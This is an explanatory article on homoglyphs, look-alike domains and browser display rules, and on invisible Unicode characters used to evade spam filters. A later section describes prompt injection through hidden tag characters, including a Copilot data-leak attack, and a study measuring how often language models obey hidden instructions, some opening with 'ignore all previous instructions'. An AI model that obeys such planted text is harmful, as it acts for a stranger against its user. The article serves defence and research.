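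Deng and colleagues tested the network on 2,000 pairs from the Consortium's data, half of them homoglyphs. It classified about 90 percent correctly, compared with 64 percent for an earlier method based on file compression. It did less well at reconstructing whole groups of homoglyphs. To measure this, they matched each official group with the predicted group that overlapped it most, then divided the number of characters the two groups shared by the total number of distinct characters in them. The average was 0.592 out of a possible 1. Leaving every character in a group of its own scores 0.430, because most official groups are small and a single character scores 0.5 against a group of two.

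They then compared all 116,294 characters that their fonts could draw. At a cosine threshold of 0.93, which they describe as arbitrary, the network predicted 8,452 homoglyphs missing from the Consortium's table. They checked samples themselves, and many seemed genuine but some were false. They also doubted whether native readers of the scripts would find all of them confusing, and called for experts or surveys to settle this.

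The 90 percent accuracy is little help in judging those 8,452, because half of the test pairs were homoglyphs, while homoglyphs are very rare among the 6.8 billion pairs in the full search. A method that wrongly accepted only one dissimilar pair in a million would still produce about 6,800 false matches in that search.

#### More fonts and more sequences

Recent projects test more fonts. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared 12,555 unlisted characters with the 26 lowercase Latin letters and the ten digits, using an average of about seven fonts for each character. The search found 793 look-alikes from 96 scripts. It left out Chinese characters and Korean syllables, which paultendo searched separately in *28 CJK and Hangul characters look like Latin letters*. That search found only 28 look-alikes among 122,862 candidates.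 Another search found 248 cross-script pairs that no standard covers.

Comparing sequences of characters produces far more look-alikes than comparing single characters. The Consortium's table contains 2,103 hand-chosen mappings that involve several characters. In *"oy" is ѹ*, paultendo compared the outlines stored in font files, which do not depend on screen resolution, and found 571,753 pairs. A program scored these pairs above a similarity threshold, but only human judgments could establish how many would deceive anyone.

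Testing more fonts can also shrink the list. The security company Whisper took candidate pairs from the Consortium's table and drew them with the fonts and text software of three browser set-ups. It found 2,402 confusable pairs, but only 400, or 17 percent, were confusable in all three. The company publishes a separate list for each set-up and does not add pairs by transitivity, which it says creates false pairs.

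*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* also found that the closest look-alikes are rare and unevenly spread across languages. It measured how much hidden information a text could carry if a writer replaced letters with look-alikes from other scripts. Substitutes within 0.02 of the original on its similarity scale provided 13.2 percent of that capacity in English, 2.8 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Bengali and Arabic. Fonts use the same drawing for two characters mainly when the characters come from Latin, Cyrillic and Greek.

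*FinixDoc* (2026), a project on reading financial documents by computer, uses a similarity measure suited to Chinese. It covers more than 4,500 common characters, compares both their images and their stroke order, and takes the highest resulting score for each pair. Because one strong resemblance is enough to count two characters as look-alikes, the measure misses fewer pairs but includes more doubtful ones.

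### Missed look-alikes and false alarms

Loosening a threshold catches more imitations but also flags more innocent text. Some false alarms arise because many programs resize every character to fill the same square before comparing them, so a thin Latin l can match a wide Chinese character. In *When shape similarity lies*, paultendo found that 11.5 percent of the scored pairs differed extremely in natural size. Those pairs look identical after resizing but would stand out in a line of text. Other matches depend on unusual settings. Some components of Korean syllables resemble Latin letters, but in normal Korean they appear only inside a syllable block, where they look different. They could still deceive someone in a username.

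Legitimate text in several scripts is harder to handle because it can resemble text in another script without any intent to deceive. The Russian word for sugar, сахар, looks like "caxap" because all its letters have Latin look-alikes. A test for whether a string has a look-alike in another script will therefore flag it. The Unicode Consortium warns that its own test of this kind is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. It suggests considering the context as well. For example, an all-Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is appropriate under the Russian ending .рф but suspicious under .com.

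Banning mixed scripts also blocks legitimate text. "β-carotene" combines Greek and Latin, and the Consortium's examples of deliberate mixing include "Teχ" and "Toys-Я-Us". No restriction level can separate "Toys-Я-Us" from the fake "pаypal", since both mix Latin with Cyrillic. A skeleton comparison can, but only if the program has a list of genuine names that includes "paypal". A list of the thousand most popular sites would miss 91 of the malicious domain names that Suzuki and colleagues detected, because they imitated sites outside it.

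They searched 955,512 registered .com names that used characters beyond the basic English set for imitations of 10,000 popular .com names, and the results give some idea of the trade-off in practice. The last column shows how many of the detected names also appeared on hpHosts, a community blacklist.

| Table used | Names flagged | On the blacklist |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium's table | 436 | 28 (6.4%) |
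| SimChar | 3,110 | 222 (7.1%) |
| Both | 3,280 | 242 (7.4%) |

Adding SimChar increased the number of flagged names more than sevenfold without lowering the share known to be malicious. This is good evidence that the Consortium's table alone misses many real imitations, including accented ones that a careful reader could spot. Not all of the remaining 93 percent were false alarms, because blacklists are incomplete and many of the names were for sale or displayed only advertisements. But 178 redirected visitors to the genuine sites, whose owners had registered the look-alikes as a precaution. The flagged name with the second-highest traffic was döviz.com, a working website whose name is the correctly spelled Turkish word for foreign currency.

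## Look-alike domain names and browser display rules

Domain names are a natural target for homoglyphs because people check them by eye, while computers compare them character by character. If a Cyrillic look-alike replaces one Latin letter in a name, the Domain Name System (DNS), the network of servers that translates names into numerical addresses, treats the result as a separate name, which may have a different owner. Browser makers can't stop anyone from registering such a name and can only choose how to display it.

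### How Punycode works

For many years domain names could contain only the letters a to z, digits and a few other characters. Internationalized domain names (IDNs) can also contain accented letters and characters from other scripts. Barnett (2023), in *IDN-tifying trends*, gives the examples münchen.de and яндекс.рф, the Russian address of the search company Yandex.

DNS servers still work with ASCII characters, so before looking up an internationalized domain name (IDN), the browser converts each label (a part of the name between dots) into ASCII. The conversion uses an encoding called Punycode, and the prefix xn-- marks the result. For example, the Austrian railway's öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at.

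If both a's in "paypal.com" are Cyrillic, the name becomes xn--pypl-53dc.com. Punycode writes the ASCII letters first, in order, which gives pypl. It then adds a hyphen and a compressed record, 53dc, of the missing characters and their positions.

That record, 53dc, encodes two numbers. There are five places to insert a character into pypl, counting both ends. A decoder counts through all five for U+0080, the first code point outside ASCII, then all five for U+0081, and so on. The Cyrillic а is U+0430, which is 944 code points after U+0080, so the decoder passes 944 × 5 = 4,720 places before it reaches that letter. The place after the first p is one step further, so the first number is 4,721.

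Punycode writes this number as 53d. The letters a to z stand for 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 for 26 to 35, so 5, 3 and d mean 31, 29 and 3. The least valuable digit comes first, and in this example each later digit is worth 35 times the one before:

31 + 29 × 35 + 3 × 35² = 4,721.

The final c stands for 2, so the decoder moves two places on, past the y and the second p, and inserts another Cyrillic а.

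The Punycode and Unicode spellings refer to the same domain. A reader has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong in the Punycode form but almost no chance in the Unicode form.

### From paypaI.com to an all-Cyrillic apple.com

The PayPal scam of July 2000 used only English letters, with a capital I in place of the small l in "paypal.com". Domain names ignore the difference between capital and small letters, so "paypaI.com" was the same address as paypai.com. The trick worked in the text of an email, but a modern browser would reveal it by displaying the domain name in small letters.

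On 7 April 2000, an anonymous website styled to look like the Bloomberg news service published a false story that PairGain Technologies was about to be bought for roughly twice its market value. The shares rose 31 percent and then collapsed. The link to the story used a numerical address instead of a domain name, which a careful investor could have questioned. The fraud led Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two computer scientists in Israel, to think about what internationalized domain names (IDNs) would make possible. *The Homograph Attack*, their paper published in February 2002, pointed out that a forger would soon be able to use a name that looked exactly like bloomberg.com.

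They showed this was practical by registering a copy of microsoft.com with Russian letters in place of the c and the o's. Most browsers at the time needed an add-on to open it. They also described a less noticeable attack, in which a site at a fake bank address passes all traffic on to the real bank and records the passwords. Customers who bookmarked the address could keep using it for years.

The article proposed four defences: ban names that mix alphabets, colour the foreign letters, highlight only words that mix alphabets, or compare each name with similar registered names and warn the user. Browser makers were slow to start, but later adopted versions of the ban and the comparison. When a public warning in 2005 showed that the attack worked in ordinary browsers, Opera's developers replied that they had implemented IDNs correctly and would change nothing. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox,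 said it was looking for a long-term solution.

By 2017 the main browsers had rules against mixed scripts, and they displayed a copy of apple.com with one Cyrillic letter as xn--pple-43d.com. Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, instead replaced every letter of "apple" with a Cyrillic look-alike to make аррӏе.com. The fourth letter, ӏ, is used in several languages of the Caucasus. Because all the letters belonged to one script, the name passed the mixed-script rules, and Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it in Unicode. In the font that Chrome and Firefox used, it was indistinguishable from apple.com, although CIO reported at the time that the l looked slightly different on a Mac.

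Zheng notified Google and Mozilla on 20 January 2017. Google added a test for labels made up entirely of characters that look like Latin letters, and released it in Chrome 58 that April. Mozilla declined to act.

### How Chromium chooses between Unicode and Punycode

The present rules have grown by this kind of repair. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives them in order. The browser converts each label to Unicode, examines it separately, and displays Punycode if any of the following is true:

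1. The label breaks the technical rules for IDNs, for example by starting with a combining accent.
2. It contains a character outside the Unicode Consortium's approved list for identifiers.
3. It contains a character on Chromium's own list of disallowed characters.
4. It mixes scripts in a forbidden way. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek may not mix with one another, and unaccented Latin letters may mix only with Chinese, Japanese or Korean.
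5. It mixes numbering systems, such as European and Bengali digits.
6. It contains something invisible, such as the same combining mark twice in a row.
7. It uses a character in an unusual way, such as the Catalan raised dot anywhere except between two l's.
8. It is a mixed-script confusable by the Consortium's test.
9. All its letters belong to a set of Latin look-alikes in one other script, and the ending of the domain does not suit that script.
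10. It consists only of digits and characters that resemble digits.
11. It matches a pattern that Chromium lists as dangerous.
12. The skeleton of the registered name, after the browser has removed accents, equals that of a popular domain.

A label that passes all twelve appears in Unicode.

| Name | First test that stops it | What the browser displays |
|---|---|---|
| pаypаl.com, two Cyrillic letters | 4 | xn--pypl-53dc.com |
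| аррӏе.com, all Cyrillic | 9 | xn--80ak6aa92e.com |
| googlé.com | 12 | xn--googl-fsa.com |
| öbb.at | none | öbb.at |

Test 9 addresses Zheng's example. It considers the top-level domain (the ending, such as .com) because an all-Cyrillic name is normal under .ru or .ua. Only test 12 checks which site a name might be imitating. It would also catch the first two names in the table, but it protects only the sites on its list. Tests 4 and 9 also protect sites too small for any list of popular domains, such as a small shop's.

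Chrome also shows a full-page warning before a suspicious site opens, a safeguard Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *New Chrome Protections from Deception* (2019). According to Chromium, the warning appears when a name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or as a site the user has recently spent time on. The second condition helps protect customers of smaller sites, such as a local bank. Chrome doesn't show the warning for sites the user visits regularly. Companies that have bought look-alikes of their own names as a precaution can avoid the warning by redirecting visitors to their main site.

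### Firefox, Safari and the registries

Firefox at first relied on registries, the organisations that run top-level domains, to prevent look-alike names. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that until 2012 the browser displayed Unicode only in names under top-level domains on an approved list. The registry itself had to apply, and Mozilla checked its precautions against imitation before adding the domain. The list became unmanageable as new top-level domains multiplied, so Firefox moved to script rules similar to Chromium's.

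Mozilla did not add anything like test 9. In the reply that Zheng quotes, it maintained that software could not detect whole-script imitations, and that if a registry lacked proper safeguards, as .com's did, finding and buying them was "sadly the responsibility of domain owners". Google's fix showed that software could detect at least some of them. Mozilla made a better point on its policy page, where it says that checking a domain against every other one in existence is impossible. Chromium's test 12 avoids this problem only by checking against a short list. Firefox users who wanted protection in 2017 had to change a hidden setting so that the browser displayed every IDN in Punycode.

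Safari was not vulnerable to Zheng's domain because Apple had chosen to display whole scripts in Punycode if they contained too many Latin look-alikes. Internet Explorer relied on the computer's language settings, so it was vulnerable only on machines set up for Russian or another Cyrillic language. When Krebs on Security (2018) tried an all-Cyrillic ca.com the next year, Chrome, Safari and recent Microsoft browsers all displayed the Punycode.

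Registries can refuse a name before any browser displays it. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, tells registries in its guidelines to keep each label to one script, except for languages such as Japanese that normally use several. The major registries already followed such rules when Chromium tightened test 4 to its present form. Chromium's developers reasoned that the change would have no practical effect on names managed by those registries and would protect users from registries with laxer rules. They coordinated the change with Mozilla.

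Script rules don't block look-alikes within the Latin script. TechSpective (2020) reports that Matt Hamilton, of the security company Soluble, found that registries accepted Latin letters that closely resemble the ordinary a, g and l, which made it possible to imitate walmart.com or washingtonpost.com. More than a dozen such domains had appeared since 2017. Aleph Security (2020) used the Icelandic letter þ in faceþookmail.com to show how an attacker could imitate email from Facebook. Registries also don't control subdomains, so whoever owns example.com can put any label in front of it.

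Hu and colleagues tested the main desktop and mobile browsers, in versions from January 2015 to April 2020, by feeding each one look-alike names and recording how it displayed them. Every browser had weaknesses that an attacker could use. In 2020, University of Illinois researchers told Mozilla about look-alike names that mix Latin letters with accented extended Latin ones. Their report, *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*, by wanggang1107, noted that certain imitations consistently appeared in Unicode.

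### The two letters that passed in October 2026

In October 2026, researchers at Have I Been Squatted, a company that looks for imitation domains, showed that two letters could still get a name past Chromium's tests: the Cyrillic ө and the Latin ƙ, a hooked k used in Hausa, a West African language. The company registered 20 demonstration domains that resembled those of Apple, SpaceX, Okta, Nike and others. Antipov (2026) reported in *Кириллическая «ө» и хаусанская «ƙ» научили фишеров обманывать Chrome и Edge* that the method still worked at the time of the research in Chrome 154 and in Microsoft's Edge, which uses the same code.

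The domain name аррӏө.com differs from Zheng's only in its last letter. It is entirely Cyrillic, so it passes test 4. Test 9 applies only when all the letters are on the list of Latin look-alikes. The ө is not on that list, so the test doesn't apply, even though the other four letters are. Test 12 then compares the name's skeleton with those of nearly 8,500 popular sites, but the skeleton keeps the bar across the ө, so it doesn't match that of apple.com.

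Script rules don't catch the Latin example, oƙta.com, because all its letters are Latin. Its skeleton keeps the hook as a separate mark, so it doesn't match the skeleton of okta.com. Removing accents doesn't help, apparently because the browser does that before it computes the skeleton, when the ƙ is still a single letter.

Both names get through because they differ slightly from their targets. A reader who looks closely can see the bar or the hook. It is uncertain whether people usually notice such marks, though almost nobody in the Japanese study could point to the altered g in booking.com.

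The full-page warning catches some of these names. Antipov describes it as checking for exact matches, single substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters, so аррӏө can fail to trigger it by differing in more places. Short names get less protection, so oƙta.com can open without a warning if the user has never visited the real Okta.

Display also matters in email. Gmail displayed all 20 sender domains in Unicode, while the web version of Outlook displayed them in Punycode. The researchers did not test spam filters or link scanning, so this doesn't show that the messages would reach an inbox. They had no evidence that criminals were using the method on a large scale, and Antipov's report includes no response from Google. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Typo-squatting attacks with major domains are still viable* ranks Chromium's rules as the most advanced of their kind, so the finding is, if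 anything, more worrying for users of other browsers.

### How many look-alike domains exist

*Cutting through the Confusion* (Holgers, Watson and Gribble, 2006), the earliest large measurement of look-alike domains, found little cause for concern. The researchers recorded web traffic at their university and queried the DNS for look-alikes of the sites people visited. Many popular sites had look-alikes, mostly within the Latin alphabet, which usually displayed advertisements. None of the observed users visited one during the nine days of recording.

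Later counts cover far more names. Liu and colleagues searched the records of 56 top-level domains for *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names* (2018). Barnett did the same in 2023 for generic top-level domains, which include .com but not country endings such as .de. Have I Been Squatted searched .com.

| Count | IDNs searched | Compared with | Look-alikes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2018 | 1.4 million | well-known brand domains | 1,516 |
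| Suzuki and colleagues, 2019 | 955,512, all .com | 10,000 popular .com names | 3,280 |
| Barnett, 2023 | 1.3 million | the ten most valuable brands | 388 |
| Have I Been Squatted, 2026, as told by Antipov | all in .com | ordinary .com names | 161,894 pairs |

The totals can't be read as a trend because they depend mainly on the length of the comparison list and how strictly each project defined resemblance. The last figure counts every pair of look-alike .com names in which one is an IDN. Many of these pairs must be innocent, since a German company and an English one can easily have names that differ only by an umlaut.

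The malicious share is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues found just over 6,000 of their 1.4 million IDNs on blacklists, or about 0.4 percent. Among the look-alikes that Suzuki and colleagues detected, the share was 7.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different blacklists, but the wide gap suggests that resemblance to a popular site is a warning sign. *Real-time Detection of Internationalized Brand Abuse And Other IDN-Based Misconduct* (Schiffman, 2018) presents a page that appeared that spring at coinbȧse.com, which differs from the address of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase by one dot above the a. Its address began with https, which indicates that the connection was encrypted but not who ran the site.

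Most IDNs are not imitations. Of the 1.3 million that Barnett searched, 0.03 percent were look-alikes of ten brands. About 506,000 of the names are in Chinese, 136,000 in Korean and 113,000 in German.

### The cost to people who write in other scripts

Strict display rules also disadvantage the owners of those ordinary names. As test 9 is worded, a sugar merchant who registered the Russian name сахар.com would see it displayed in Punycode, even if nobody wanted to visit the Latin-letter "caxap.com". The name scope.com would still display normally, although Cyrillic letters can imitate it just as exactly. Punycode also makes the merchant's name harder for Russian readers to check, because they can recognize сахар.com by eye but can't tell one string beginning with xn-- from another.

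The bias used to be greater. Until 2016 Chrome displayed a Chinese domain in Punycode unless the user had added Chinese to the browser's language settings. Schappo (2016) welcomed the end of that rule in *good changes in google chrome*, a post to a mailing list for people who want software to accept domain names in every script. ICANN also corrected itself, accepting the ending .бг for Bulgaria years after refusing it because it looked too much like Brazil's .br.

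Google replies that it has kept the burden small. Chromium's developers acknowledge on their policy page that many Chrome users read addresses in other scripts, and argue that showing Punycode or warnings too widely would make the web harder for them to use. When the developers introduced the 2016 rules, they counted the real names affected. All of the roughly 860,000 names under .рф still appeared in Unicode. Only 48 of 200,000 IDNs under .xyz turned into Punycode, and 3 of 25,000 under .jp. These counts support Google's claim, but they predate test 9, the rule most likely to affect a legitimate Cyrillic name under .com.

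Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter, so the present script rules don't treat CNNenEspañol.com as mixed. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had worried that a ban on mixing alphabets would block that name. Minor complaints about the display rules continue. For example, DNS NJ (2026), in *Proposal*, asked Chromium to display emoji in subdomains when the parent domain has a verified owner.

Mozilla's refusal in 2017 avoided treating Cyrillic unequally but left Firefox users exposed to Zheng's domain. A password manager can protect users while treating every script alike. It compares the underlying characters of the address with those it saved earlier, so it won't fill in a password at аррӏө.com, however the browser displays the name. Passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key tied to one domain, work on the same principle. Both protect people only when they sign in, so neither would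 have helped the investors who believed the PairGain story after reading it on a web page.

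## Invisible characters

Invisible characters don't change the visible letters, whereas a careful reader may notice homoglyphs because fonts often draw them slightly differently from the letters they replace.

Attackers use invisible characters mainly in two ways. They can split a word, so that a filter looking for "funding" finds only "fun" and "ding". Almost any single invisible character can do this. They can also store a message that software can read but people can't see, which requires a series of characters in a meaningful order and a recipient able to interpret them. The same characters also appear in attacks on search engines and in malicious code.

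Unicode classifies most invisible characters as "default ignorable", which means that a renderer that doesn't support one should display nothing in its place. A program that looks only for "format" characters will miss some of them, including variation selectors and the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F). Despite its name, the combining grapheme joiner doesn't join characters, and it mainly affects how software sorts words.

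### What the characters are for

| Character | Code point | Purpose | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Allows a line break | Thai, Khmer, Burmese |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps neighbouring letters from connecting | Persian, Indic scripts |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Connects neighbouring characters | Indic scripts, emoji |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks where a word may divide | Long words in narrow columns |
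| Word joiner | U+2060 | Prevents a line break | Expressions such as "base+delta" |
| Byte order mark | U+FEFF | Shows how a file stores its bytes | The start of some text files |
| Variation selectors | U+FE0F and others | Choose a form of the character before them | Emoji, Mongolian, Chinese characters |
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Spell out a code | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

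Persian writers need the non-joiner in everyday words. In the verb *mi-khāham* ("I want"), for example, standard spelling keeps the prefix *mi* apart from the rest. Without a non-joiner, the two parts would run together. An ordinary space would leave too wide a gap and could leave the prefix alone at the end of a line. Iran's national character standard calls the non-joiner a "pseudo space".

In Indic scripts, both joiners affect how consonants combine. A sign called the virama removes a consonant's built-in vowel, and the consonant then often merges with the next one into a single shape. A writer can add a joiner after the virama to request a reduced "half-form" of the first consonant instead. A non-joiner in the same position keeps the two consonants separate and usually leaves the virama visible. The Unicode Consortium recommends that search tools and spell-checkers ignore joiners in most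 text, but warns that doing so in Indic scripts can erase distinctions that matter to readers.

Emoji made the zero-width joiner common in English text too. The rainbow flag emoji consists of a white flag, a variation selector, a joiner and a rainbow. According to a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, a user of the email program Thunderbird pasted this emoji into a draft. The program kept all four characters in the body but only the flag and the rainbow in the subject line, so the emoji appeared there as two separate pictures.

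A variation selector changes the display only if the Unicode Consortium has listed its combination with the preceding character. For example, U+FE0F specifies the emoji version after the sign #. It normally does nothing after an ordinary letter, so attackers can add selectors to English text without changing its appearance. Normalization doesn't remove selectors, because the Consortium designed the listed combinations to survive it.

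The Tags block contains 97 characters, nearly all of them invisible counterparts of the basic English letters, digits and signs. The Unicode Consortium originally meant them for labelling the language of a passage, but deprecated them in version 5.1 because the scheme was complicated and unnecessary. It later reinstated all but one, U+E0001, for use in emoji. The flag of Wales, for example, is encoded as a black flag followed by the tag versions of g, b, w, l and s, for "Great Britain, Wales", and a final tag that marks the end. The flags of England and Scotland are encoded the same way. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, any code in the international list of regions is valid in such a sequence, but in 2020 the only other flag in use was the Texan one, which only WhatsApp supported.

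Some invisible characters get into text by accident, so even harmless messages can contain stray ones. For example, if someone joins two files without removing the byte order mark at the start of the second, the mark ends up in the middle of the combined file.

### Splitting words and links

Spammers were splitting words long before researchers tried the method on language models. In a well-documented case from November 2018, described by the security company Check Point, attackers put zero-width characters in the middle of web addresses in phishing emails. The addresses looked normal to recipients, but Microsoft's Office 365 failed to recognize them as addresses, so it neither checked the site's reputation nor applied Safe Links, its service for screening links. Microsoft fixed the fault by 9 January 2019, and three days later Stakhov (2019), the developer of the open-source spam filter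 Rspamd, recorded a change titled *[Feature] Core: Ignore and mark invisible spaces*.

Kopriva (2025), in *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing*, explains that attackers like the method because a link containing a zero-width character can still work when clicked, and invisible characters can also break up suspicious words in the message. The "shy" in the title refers to the soft hyphen, which programmers abbreviate to SHY.

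By 2021 the soft hyphen and the word joiner were common enough in malicious email for Microsoft to track them, and it found that their use was steadily increasing. In one message the attacker put soft hyphens between all the letters of a heading, which looked normal until the reader narrowed the window enough to break words across lines. Another email had invisible characters in the words "Keep current Password", which linked to an imitation of Microsoft's sign-in page. Some campaigns put invisible characters in every word, particularly words that referred to Microsoft or its products.

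According to the same report, attackers also inserted ordinary letters with a font size of zero, a trick easily confused with this one. As with a malicious font, a search for unusual code points won't find these letters.

Later cases differ mainly in which invisible character is used and where it appears. LevelBlue, another security company, found non-joiners scattered through the words of a scam email and, in a separate case, byte order marks repeated inside a shortened link. The SANS Internet Storm Center described an October 2025 email with soft hyphens in both its subject line and body. Sublime Security's *Body* (2026), a rule from June, looks for student-loan scams in which invisible characters break up strings of digits. Such scams ask the victim to call a number, and the invisible characters can prevent a filter from reading that number and comparing it with a list of known ones.

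### The loan emails of 2026

The largest documented case was found by accident. In September 2026 Microsoft reported that its researchers had been searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants. They had written a detection rule, or signature, that picked out messages containing any character from the Tags block.

The first version kept matching harmless messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded those flags, most of the remaining matches came from email-security services, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. These matches gave Microsoft a baseline of harmless traffic against which a real attack would stand out.

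| Date in 2026 | Matching messages |
|---|---|
| Sunday 8 February | about 21,000 |
| Monday 9 February | over 1.3 million |
| Thursday 26 February | 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | about 80 percent fewer per weekday |
| After 15 May | few, with occasional small spikes |

The first two rows count everything that matched the signature, and the others count messages from senders that Microsoft linked to the campaign. Microsoft's chart caption puts the earlier baseline in the low thousands, which doesn't fit well with 21,000. With either baseline, matches rose at least sixtyfold overnight.

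The messages offered business loans and lines of credit. When the researchers examined a sample, they found no hidden instructions. The senders had put one invisible character, the tag version of a space (U+E0020), inside words that a filter might look for. "Funding" became "fun", the tag character and "ding". In UTF-8 the word grew from seven bytes to eleven:

| Displayed word | Bytes in UTF-8 |
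|---|---|
| funding | 66 75 6E 64 69 6E 67 |
| funding, with U+E0020 | 66 75 6E F3 A0 80 A0 64 69 6E 67 |

The split defeats an exact search for the word, but Microsoft thinks the attackers were more interested in misleading the machine-learning models that now do much of the spam classification. A model's tokenizer might turn the word into "fun", a rare or unknown token, and "ding". Removing invisible characters beforehand defeats the trick, because the model then receives the ordinary word.

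Other parts of the campaign were also designed to look routine. On 9 February alone, the emails came from 148 finance-themed domains, whose names combined a small set of words such as "capital", "boost", "guardian" and "funding". The busiest domain accounted for about 30,000 matches, just over 2 percent of the day's total, so blocking any one of them would have made little difference. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service that routes links in outgoing mail through its own tracking addresses. Recipients who checked a link would therefore have seen a reputable company's address. Over the two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92 percent of the daily volume came from one range of network addresses. Defenders could not block that range without also blocking mail from ActiveCampaign's legitimate customers.

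The emails went out on weekdays and almost stopped every weekend, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk sending. Microsoft connected the campaign to emails with a US Small Business Administration theme that the security company Fortra had already documented, about a year earlier according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. The campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters in February and continued after they dropped them.

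### What one company's figures can show

Microsoft's counts are good evidence that someone used tag characters in email on a very large scale, and of when they started and stopped, but much weaker evidence that the characters worked. Over 99 percent of the messages were flagged by protections that didn't depend on detecting the characters, such as the reputation of the sender and the links, and a check that reads the visible words from an image of the message. Microsoft doesn't report what happened to the rest. On the peak day, 1 percent would have been about 24,000 messages, which could still be worthwhile for a criminal who pays almost nothing to send each one.

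The figures also don't show how many people opened the emails, replied or lost money, because they count only matches with a signature. They cover only mail that passed through Microsoft's filters, and another provider may have caught far fewer of the messages, or more. Microsoft also sells the product whose performance it is describing, though none of this makes the counts wrong.

The best test of whether the tag characters helped would be to send the same email through a filter with and without them. ActiveCampaign did something like this on its own moderation system. It told Microsoft that messages with invisible characters received the same verdicts as the plain versions, and that it treats heavy use of these characters as suspicious. The result is reassuring about the characters but less so about the moderation, because a filter that lets through both versions of a scam also gives them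 the same verdict. ActiveCampaign's service had sent out millions of these emails.

The senders used the characters for three months, which suggests that they saw some benefit or at least no harm. They may have stopped because filters had adapted, or for some unrelated reason.

### Messages that only software can read

Microsoft's researchers had expected to find ASCII smuggling, which hides text using the invisible counterparts that almost every ASCII character has in the Tags block. An attacker can use these characters to put a whole sentence in a web page or an email without it appearing on screen. If someone asks an AI assistant to summarize the page or email, the assistant works from the stored text and may take the hidden sentence as an instruction.

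This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material that a language model reads. A person who checks the document first will see nothing wrong. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used tag characters in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could leak private data through a link. Hidden messages can also be benign, like the marks that Li and colleagues hid in documents to protect the owners.

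*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often language models follow such messages. The title reverses the idea of a CAPTCHA, a test that people can pass and machines can't. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to give a specific wrong answer. A model complied if it gave only the hidden answer, and ignored the hidden text if it answered the visible question. Because the two answers always differed, a program could grade the responses.

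Graves hid the instructions in two ways, with tag characters and with zero-width characters. He also varied how much help the model received. In some tests it got none. In others, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) either mentioned that certain invisible characters were present and contained an instruction, or explained in full how to read them. Each model was tested with and without a tool for running Python code. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 graded answers, including controls with no hidden text.

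| Model | Complied, without the tool | Complied, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model could write a short program to decode the hidden characters instead of having to recognize them itself. Graves calls tool access the largest factor in compliance. But these percentages are averages over all the levels of help, and in three quarters of the tests with hidden text, the model had been told that the text was there. Without a hint, compliance was between 0 and 11 percent with the tool and at most 1.1 percent without it. High compliance required both the tool and a hint, and with both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98 to 100 percent.

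Graves acknowledges that the low figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only plant text in a web page or an email. The high figures show what the models could do when prompted, and apply to an attacker who can also influence the model's instructions, for example by supplying the description of a plug-in that the assistant uses.

The companies' models also differed in which invisible characters they could read. In the benign tests, with hints and the tool, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters but only 48 to 68 percent of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suspects that the tokenizers or the training data are responsible but did not test either explanation.

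The paper compares polite hidden messages, which only request the wrong answer, with aggressive ones, which begin with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Sonnet complied more often with the aggressive messages (59.6 percent against 43.7), while Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often. However, the aggressive messages always came with full decoding instructions, whereas the averages for the polite ones appear to include tests with partial hints or none, which would have lowered those averages. Sonnet's higher rate may therefore have nothing to do with the wording. The lower rates for Opus and GPT-5.2 are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra decoding help, and they fit Graves's suggestion that the companies had trained these models to resist openly hostile instructions.

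All the hidden instructions were harmless, since following one only made the model answer a trivia question wrong. A model might be more careful if the message asked it to send someone's files to a stranger. Graves tested only single questions rather than long tasks in which an assistant reads many documents. Both companies have since released newer models.

### Why rare characters are easy to flag

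Spammers had mostly used zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and similar characters before, so tag characters were a reasonable choice for an attacker hoping to use characters that the filter's builders had not thought of. For example, Sublime Security's rule for student-loan scams requires three invisible characters in a row from a list of eleven that includes no tag characters, so it would not match the split "funding".

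By hiding the word "funding", the senders made their emails easier to identify, because hardly anyone else uses the character. If as many innocent messages matched Microsoft's signature on 9 February as on the day before, they made up less than 2 percent of that day's matches. Over the whole period, the finance-themed senders accounted for about 96 percent of matches. Few words are as reliable a sign of a scam, and "funding" is not one of them because it appears in a lot of honest business mail.

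The accuracy of such a rule depends on the traffic it is applied to. On 8 February the same signature matched about 21,000 messages, most of them presumably legitimate, so deleting every match would have done more harm than good that day. Microsoft recommends treating tag characters as a strong warning sign and combining them with other evidence, such as the pattern of the sender's name, when high precision is needed.

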